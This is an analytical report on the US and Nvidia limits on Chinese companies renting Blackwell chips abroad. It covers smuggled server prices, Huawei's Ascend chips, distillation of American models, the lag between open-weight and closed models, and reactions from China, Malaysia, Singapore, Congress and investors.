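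Radar Digital's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift to Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are turning to desktop GPUs for training, although these cards generally lack the fast direct links that large training runs need.

The US still bars sales of Blackwell data-centre chips to China. Trump has said it might allow them in two or three years, once Nvidia has a newer generation, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

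### What the price of a B300 server shows

In October 2026 a B300 system sold for about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China. The international price only makes sense for a single server with eight GPUs, although Sputnik's Chinese-language service, summarising the Financial Times, called the system "rack-scale" and Downing's headline called it a rack. At $600,000, each of the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack-scale GB300 system would cost just over $8,000. *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in 财经杂志 (Caijing), gives a US factory price of about $550,000 for one B300 server.

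A buyer in China therefore paid $350,000 for each GPU instead of $75,000, a premium of $2.2 million per server.

The premium began to grow long before anyone reported the 49% limit. *美管制難擋中企強勁需求* (TechNews, 2026) relays Financial Times interviews with Chinese chip traders in June, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a price from late November. The table combines these with the other reports. Dollar prices are converted at about 6.6 yuan to the dollar.

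| Date | Price of a B300 server in China, in yuan | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | 4 million | TechNews |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million | 财经杂志 |
| June | more than 8 million | TechNews |
| September | more than 15 million | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October | 17 million or more | 财经杂志 |
| October | about 18.5 million | Sputnik |
| Late October | more than 20 million (Blackwell servers) | AsiaOne |
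| 26 November | up to about 22 million | Ferreira |
| 3 December | about 20 million | 方 |

The price had more than quadrupled by October and changed fairly little after the news of the limit. It rose most steeply between June and September, when Nvidia more than halved the number of Asian customers that could buy its chips. That cut is a more likely cause than the limit because it directly reduced the supply of servers that smugglers could get. The limit may also have raised the price, since Nvidia reportedly told its customers about it over several months, but the two effects can't be separated using the price data.

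The premium is also an imperfect measure of scarcity because the buyer of a smuggled server pays for more than computing power. Middlemen take a share, and everyone involved runs a legal risk. Some buyers may need the chips inside China because they can't send their data abroad. The premium shows that these buyers wanted more Blackwell servers than smugglers could supply, but it doesn't measure how many chips Chinese companies lacked overall or how hard it was to rent them in Malaysia.

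Most of the figures are asking prices, which can be far above what buyers pay. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) makes this point about a late-October quote of more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or more than 750,000 yuan per chip. A Chinese university's procurement record from the same month lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The server price also covers other expensive parts, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

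Buyers may not find a server even if they are willing to pay the asking price. Ferreira reported that getting restricted chips in Shenzhen only required asking the right person. But a week later, 方 reported that, according to resellers, B300s there had long been out of stock and buyers were settling for H200s, H100s or even A100s. One broker in the 财经杂志 article had spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal.

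Rental prices are a better measure of the market that the limit and the rule affect. In the US, the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, while in China it rose by nearly 10% from the middle of November. 方 attributes the Chinese increase to the US rule, because customers who could not buy servers rented instead. The increase is modest and covers only a few weeks, but it began after the rule, whereas most of the increase in server prices came before it.

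These prices also explain why Chinese companies valued overseas rentals so highly. Renting eight B300s at $7.19 an hour each costs about $504,000 a year. One server in China costs $2.8 million, enough to rent eight B300s for more than five and a half years, by which time the chips would be several generations old. The buyer of a server would also have to pay for electricity and a building.

### Changes at individual companies

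Reuters published the most detailed account of company plans on 2 December. According to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. The story cites four unnamed people and attributes the change to the November rule, but does not mention the 49% limit.

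Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, one person said. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting the chips, and would move most of that budget if it lost access altogether. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas. None of the three companies has decided how much to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule.

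Very little of the evidence about individual companies comes from the companies themselves:

| Company | Public statements and records | Reports from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Documents from Nscale's share sale show that a ByteDance subsidiary was its largest customer in 2025 | Moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget |
| Alibaba | Its chief executive said on 19 November that it might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity | Moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget |
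| Tencent | Its president said of the US rule on 18 November: "It sets everyone back in China" | May move up to half of its budget; plans to rent GB300s in Indonesia |
| Moonshot | A White House adviser said in July that it had trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand | Looking for GPUs in Europe; warned that losing overseas chips could stretch the time between major releases from six months to over a year |
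| DeepSeek | No public statement on its Nvidia supply in these reports | Chinese officials told it in or before July that it could get permission to buy some H200s |

Tencent's remark is the clearest public statement, and it is about the rule. Alibaba's target covers data centres in general, so a lower target could reflect costs or a shortage of Chinese chips as well as the rule.

Singapore business filings also show that an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, provided financing to Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed unit that leased space from DayOne. The filings do not establish that Alibaba used Speedmatrix's chips. If it did, the US blacklisting of Speedmatrix has probably ended that access or soon will.

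## Can Chinese-made chips and cheaper training methods replace the rented capacity?

Chinese-made chips can handle much of the work of running finished models, and several Chinese companies have trained whole models on them. But there are too few of these chips to replace the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were using abroad in April 2026, and Moonshot still relied on overseas Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. Distillation and more efficient model designs reduce the computing power a developer needs, though training a leading model still takes a large cluster. All of this began before news of the 49% limit, and nobody has reported that the limit caused any of it.

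### Chinese AI chips in late 2026

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, and its main chip in use is the Ascend 910C. It is projected to have roughly 60% of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026 (Hart, 2026, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*). *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) lists six other suppliers: Biren, Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX. Some of the smaller companies are growing very fast from almost nothing. Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, but that is only about 8% of what Nvidia earned in a single quarter from licensed H200-generation sales to China.

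Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). His claim relies on Huawei's own data, and outselling Nvidia there is fairly easy because the US and Chinese governments have both held back its sales.

The 910C runs large language models at an estimated 60% to 70% of the speed of an H100. Hart puts its throughput in 4-bit arithmetic at about a seventh of the B300's. That comparison favours the B300, because 4-bit arithmetic is its fastest mode. Developers use 4-bit arithmetic mainly to run models, and the gap is smaller in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

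Huawei's next generation should narrow the gap somewhat. Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) gives these dates and uses:

| Huawei chip | Expected | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027, three quarters early | Training models and generating answers |
| Ascend 960R | Third quarter of 2027, one quarter early | Reading users' prompts, and recommendation |

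Huawei expects each new chip to have about twice the performance of its predecessor, but its chips will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Customers also may not be able to buy many of them, even if they launch earlier. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

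By a rough calculation, Chinese companies would need about 1.5 to 1.7 million 910Cs to replace all the overseas capacity that ChinaTalk counted in April, counting each as 60% to 70% of an H100. Data centres received about 2 million AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. But that figure includes foreign chips and probably many that are weaker than the 910C, and their buyers needed them for other work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, which also suggests that replacing the rented chips would take years.

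### What holds production back?

SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, makes the 910C with a 7-nanometre process, while TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips with a more advanced one. Export controls keep the newest lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. SMIC can print very small features with older machines, but this takes more steps, and each extra step can introduce defects. SMIC therefore gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer, and building more factories does not raise that number.

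High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the second bottleneck. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data quickly, and a processor without enough of it spends much of its time waiting for data. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's supply, and the US restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei is developing its own HBM. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to produce an advanced type called HBM3E, but Stan points to a report of low yields there.

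Huawei connects more chips together to compensate for each one being weaker. This works up to a point, but a cluster with several times as many chips uses more electricity, needs more cables and switches, and has more parts that can fail during a long training run.

Software for Chinese chips is improving faster than the chips themselves. Developers have spent years tuning their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a program written for CUDA doesn't run on an Ascend chip without changes. On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Ascend, so that other companies can copy its solutions (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). When the Chinese company SenseTime released a model on 17 November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported it the same day. But that model was small, and the chipmakers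 only had to run it. Training a new model is much harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

The Chinese government began pushing companies away from Nvidia more than a year before the news of the 49% limit. In September 2025, its internet regulator told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, although several had expected to buy tens of thousands of the chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the US limits, so in this case Beijing, rather than Washington, kept the computing power out.

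About two months later the government banned all foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Stan says the ban is meant to support domestic suppliers. It guarantees customers for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, and those customers also find faults in the suppliers' products.

Reportedly, neither measure applied to chips in other countries. A private company that could not buy the RTX Pro 6000D could still rent much better Nvidia chips in Johor, so Beijing's restrictions may even have increased demand for rentals. The restrictions have also been incomplete, since Beijing let some H200s in during 2026 and the largest internet companies ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards that autumn.

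The US rule and Nvidia's shipment suspension have strengthened the case for domestic chips. A senior industry insider told Yicai Global in late November that Chinese companies would build new computing centres with Chinese AI servers next year, even if that meant slower progress and lower returns, because no major internet company dares to fall behind in AI. This is one unnamed person's forecast, but it fits the Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Neither source mentions the 49% limit as a reason.

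### Running a model and training one

Chinese chips are good enough to run large models commercially. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at this but were struggling with training. DeepSeek has since published operating data from its Ascend chips. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, and a single answer then arrived at 138 tokens a second. One Ascend card earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Chi and Xu. That is revenue before electricity and other costs, and it depends on having enough users to keep the cards busy.

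In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then improves its answers and teaches it particular skills, usually with much less computing power. Chinese developers have made more progress with post-training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, relays a Shenzhen government statement that the team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Later that month, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, listed five models trained on Chinese chips and reported that a growing number of labs were experimenting with earlier stages of training.

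The experiments have since become larger. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites a Chinese newspaper's unnamed industry sources. The main examples so far are as follows:

| Model | Developer | Chips | Work done on Chinese chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
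| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | All training, finished in June 2026 | Chi and Xu |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | All training | Chi and Xu |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | Chinese chips, number not given | Pre-training | Chi and Xu |
| V5 | DeepSeek | Ascend chips | Planned training | TechNode |

On 29 November, *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) described Xing4.1-Preview, which China Telecom had published by then. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's design to suit the chips, which are strong at multiplying tables of numbers but weaker at some other operations. These changes and other improvements made training 15% to 30% faster.

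Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion and uses about 104 billion. Training a model with Kimi's design on the same amount of text would therefore take about six times as much arithmetic and ten times as much memory for the parameters. A cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, like Meituan's, might have enough computing power, but few companies have a cluster that large.

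The leading Chinese models have depended on Nvidia for longer. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3. DeepSeek's V5 will be a better test of Chinese training chips than anything released so far. It would still be weak evidence of the limit's effects, because news of the plan for V5 appeared on the same day as the Financial Times reported the limit, and DeepSeek must have been preparing for some time.

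### What distillation saves

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and a developer trains a "student" model on the results. This is cheaper than having the student learn by trial and error. Suppose a student solves a hard programming problem once in 100 attempts. Its developer has to generate and check about 100 answers to get one correct solution for it to learn from. A teacher that usually succeeds can supply the solution in one or two attempts. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query, since a developer can reuse the answer for as many students as it likes.

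A November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows how small the training job can be. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the examples averaged an assumed 4,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 13 hours of work for one H100 at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, although the model would need several chips to hold it. Alibaba had pre-trained the same model on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5.4 million H100-hours by the same formula, or 400,000 times as much.

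The researchers could skip that much larger cost only because Alibaba had already paid it and published the model. A company that wants a bigger or better base model has to pay for pre-training itself. Distillation can provide some of the training text, but the company's chips still have to process every token. A student model also learns little from its teacher about problems the teacher can't solve. A developer that relies on distillation can follow the best American models quite closely, but would need other methods to overtake them.

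### The Reuters reports on distillation

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a story of 17 November, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that this could weaken the effect of US chip restrictions. The Shanghai paper is one of its examples. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a third, from February 2026, researchers from the same university as the Shanghai paper and from the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate groups of AI agents.

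These examples show that the practice was common, but they are weaker evidence that China expanded it because of the latest restrictions. All three predate the news of the 49% limit and the US rule, and their teacher models were well behind the best by November 2026. In its documents, the government encourages distillation mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories, and does not tell companies to distil American models. A factory that wants a small model to inspect car parts has a different aim from Moonshot, which is trying to match Anthropic. The story also doesn't measure how much computing power distillation has saved.

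Sources disagree about how much the leading labs owe to distillation, and each side has a reason to prefer its own account. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

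A second Reuters story gives some support to the official. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at stopping distillation, which has slowed Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it was late. If blocking distillation can delay a leading lab's main model, the lab was probably benefiting a lot from it. Moonshot has begun distilling Google and Meta models since OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

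So distillation may be a poor substitute for rented chips just when Chinese companies need one. A developer that can't get good answers from a teacher model has to generate more of its own, which takes more computing power.

### More efficient models

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Xing4.1-Preview are mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into groups and send each token through only a few. K3.1 Pro uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token, so it needs far less arithmetic than an ordinary model of the same size. But any token might need any group, so all the groups have to be kept in or near the chips' memory. The design therefore compensates more for slow processors than for a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

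Developers are also reducing the computation needed for "attention", the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In a long document, most of these comparisons are useless. The Chinese company MiniMax designed its new model, M4, to select only about 0.2% of the data for this calculation, and moved some of the work to ordinary solid-state drives. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said overall efficiency had increased 55-fold in two months. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion.

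Chi and Xu report that on 6 December Yan still gave M4 only 50 points out of 100, and blamed a lack of computing power more than anything else. A company can still be short of computing power after a 55-fold improvement, because companies that learn to do more with each chip usually want to train a better model, not do the same work with fewer chips. American developers can use most of the same methods on much larger clusters, so efficiency helps Chinese companies make progress but doesn't necessarily help them catch up.

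### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements compare "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this also compares China with the US, but only roughly.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding of six to seven months, dated 16 October, a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. In the summer, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from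 six to ten through most of 2025.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index, average since January | 4 months |

The two cybersecurity estimates don't show that the gap grew between July and October, because they use different tests and models. The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the private results may be more accurate.

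K3.1 Pro's own results vary just as much. At release it scored 55 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it came thirteenth on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

### When could an effect appear?

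None of these results can show the effect of the 49% limit. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, which Moonshot released in July. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, eleven days before the Financial Times reported the limit. Nvidia had apparently been telling customers about the limit for some months by then, but the limit exempted existing leases, and Moonshot must have had its chips for K3 well before July.

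A model's quality depends on the computing power its developer had many months earlier. Suppose a company plans to start a three-month pre-training run on an overseas cluster on 18 February 2027, followed by two months of post-training and testing. It loses the cluster the day before, when the US rule's grace period for existing services ends. The model due in July would be late or weaker, and benchmark comparisons couldn't show the loss before then. Nvidia's limit alone would probably take longer to affect benchmarks, because it affects companies only when they need new contracts.

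Delays may be visible sooner than weaker results. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but a person familiar with the matter said the US rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. People familiar with the matter have also warned that Moonshot could need at least a year between major releases if it lost its overseas chips. In that case, the successor to K3 would arrive in mid-2027 at the earliest instead of around January.

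Even a clear delay will be hard to interpret. Z.ai's model was already late because of the safeguards against distillation, and a company that moves its training to Huawei chips may lose some months to software problems whatever happens abroad. The measured gap can also widen because an American company releases a much better model. To isolate the effect of the 49% limit, someone would have to find a developer that lost a contract because of the limit before the rule took effect, and then follow what happened to the model it was planning to train.

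## How did governments and the industry react, and what do they disagree about?

China's foreign ministry answered a question about the 49% limit on the day the news broke, but avoided taking a position. Stronger reactions followed from 12 November onwards, in response to the Megaspeed scandal or the US export rule. China threatened countermeasures, Malaysia told its data centres to comply, and a leading member of Congress welcomed the rule. The main disagreement predates both restrictions. It is about whether the US gains or loses when Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, and who should bear the cost of stopping them.

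| Date (2026) | Who reacted | Reaction | What it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | China's foreign ministry | Did not know the details; asked for fair treatment | 49% limit |
| 12 November | Malaysia's trade minister | Considering a law on data centres and their chips | Megaspeed scandal |
| 16 November | Chairman of the House China committee | Welcomed the rule | November rule |
| 17 November | China's foreign and commerce ministries | Condemned the rule; threatened countermeasures | November rule |
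| By 17 November | Two Singapore ministries | Studying the rule | November rule |
| 18 November | Malaysia's trade minister | Told operators to comply | November rule |
| By 25 November | Malaysia's trade ministry | Warned operators not to serve seven companies | US blacklisting of Megaspeed |
| 6 December | Malaysia's prime minister | "Quite worrying"; negotiating | US chip export restrictions |

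### China

At a press conference on 3 November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about the Financial Times article. She replied that she did not know the details and that all parties should cooperate on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, according to 每经网's *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道* (2026). She did not criticise Nvidia or the US government.

She may not have wanted to comment on an unconfirmed report about a private company. The Chinese government had also spent more than a year discouraging Chinese companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, so it could hardly complain loudly that Nvidia wanted foreign cloud companies to find other customers for half their services.

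The ministry was much harsher about the US rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that on 17 November another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the US was applying its own law to companies in other countries. The commerce ministry said the same day that China would take countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure. Both said the rule went against understandings between the two presidents, who were about to meet.

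President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The two presidents did reach an agreement on military AI, but it does not affect who may rent a GPU. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

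China had reasons not to retaliate. Its trade truce with the US runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, the economist who estimated the Chinese share of Southeast Asian data centres, said Chinese officials blamed the new restrictions on divisions inside Trump's administration and wanted to stay on good terms with Trump. If China did choose to retaliate, it could reinstate its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. The ban's suspension was due to end later in November.

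### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has a lot to lose. It approved data-centre and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). That was 35.2% of all the investment it approved.

On 12 November, a few days before BIS announced the rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres. The law would require anyone planning to build one to disclose who would run it, where it would be and how many GPUs it would bring in. Johari saw no reason to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. He said he could not see which law the company might have broken if it had bought GPUs for its own data centres. His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

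The Malaysian government soon became stricter. On 13 November Johari's ministry said it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips from Malaysia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). By 18 November it was investigating Megaspeed's local unit. The next day a deputy minister told parliament that customs and enforcement agencies would help review AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry had Malaysia's investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

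Most of these steps are about chips that leave Malaysia. The country has controlled exports of American AI chips since 2025, but renting them remotely from China doesn't take them out of the country. The proposed law, as Johari described it, would not stop such rentals either. It could still help the US enforce its rule. If Malaysia knew how many chips were in each building, BIS could more easily estimate how many a Chinese customer might be using.

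On 18 November Johari said operators should comply with the US rule, which he thought would give investors "clear direction". He also wanted the US to explain how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By 6 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim sounded more worried, saying the US restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers, though he considered the situation under control for now. He asked two ministers to find out from chipmakers how much the restrictions might hurt them. Anwar had also begun talks with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, on a joint response, and wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to take a common position, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

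Singapore responded more cautiously in public. Its digital and trade ministries said they were studying the rule, consulting companies and US authorities, and looking for ways to give Singapore businesses "trusted access" to the technology. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) quotes the statement, which suggests that Singapore hoped for workable licences more than for repeal.

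Governments in the region have good reason to react politely. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the US may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or blacklistings. Ong Kian Ming, who can be blunter as a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, predicted shortly before the rule that tighter US controls would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centres. 박 reports that he expected Malaysia to suffer most, with effects in Thailand and Indonesia too.

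### Congress and the Trump administration

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule on 16 November, saying, "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Members of both parties support restricting remote access. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor or cosponsor the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China, having the Commerce Department track chips, and forcing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

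The act could still matter even though the rule now exists. BIS based the rule on its power over shipments and transfers of chips, and some of its legal claims are open to challenge. The act would give BIS authority over remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. A later administration could also withdraw a rule more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

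Pressure from Congress may increase in January, when Democrats take control after winning the midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told China Money Network that Democrats were signalling they would push for strict controls on high-end AI chips.

The administration was divided. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested on 16 November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule for Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan. BIS must now decide licence applications under a rule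 it did not write, so its decisions may be hard to predict.

### Nvidia, banks and investors

Nvidia did not discuss the 49% limit when AFP asked about it. Stan reported that the company instead said in a statement, "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long opposed US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips, so the limit was in practice a concession, though the company did not acknowledge this in its public argument.

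Banks reacted before BIS announced the rule. On 13 November, banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). This suggests that lenders' caution went well beyond the single company with delayed loans that Yicai Global described in December. The executives spoke ten days after the news of the limit, but Teoh links the sector's troubles to the smuggling investigation and possible US controls. Some of the stalled deals may resume once lenders have checked the tenants.

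Later in November, Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expected funding trouble for projects that depended heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with US rules. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project was more pessimistic, and said up to half of the capacity customers had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

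The former manager also said that operators may have contracted for more electricity than they needed, with half of it intended for Chinese customers, to fix the price before demand grew. They thought the possible profit was worth the penalty for not using it. If so, the forecast is less alarming, because some of the capacity counted as lost was never a firm plan, and cancelling it would cost much less than abandoning a half-built data centre.

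### Does renting out American chips give the US influence?

Nvidia argues, roughly, that selling widely makes customers depend on an American supplier, which gives the US government some control over what they do. In its account, a cloud company that installs Nvidia chips also trains its staff on Nvidia's software and will probably buy the next generation. If the US makes the supply unreliable, the company will look elsewhere, and the US will lose both the sales and the control. A similar argument applies to Chinese developers, who keep writing programs for Nvidia's software as long as they can rent its chips.

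This depends on whether customers can buy from other suppliers, and at present they mostly cannot. Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China, and the US rule also covers AMD's chips. Nvidia's warning may become more realistic if Chinese production improves and developers get used to Chinese software.

Malaysia's reaction supports the first half of Nvidia's argument. The trade minister told operators to obey an American rule the day before it took effect, and he would have had much less reason to do so if they could easily have bought equivalent chips from another country. But supporters of tighter controls can also cite this reaction, because it shows that the US can restrict rentals without immediately losing Malaysia's cooperation. In 2023, *All In*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, described US chip controls as a bet that industry and partner countries would eventually stop resisting.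 So far Malaysia has complied, though Anwar's search for a common ASEAN position suggests that it wants something in return.

### Do rentals defeat the purpose of the sales ban?

Supporters of tighter controls argue that a model trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand is just as good as one trained on the same chips in Beijing. If the US bans the sale of Blackwell chips to slow Chinese AI development, they say, it makes little sense to allow unlimited rentals. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

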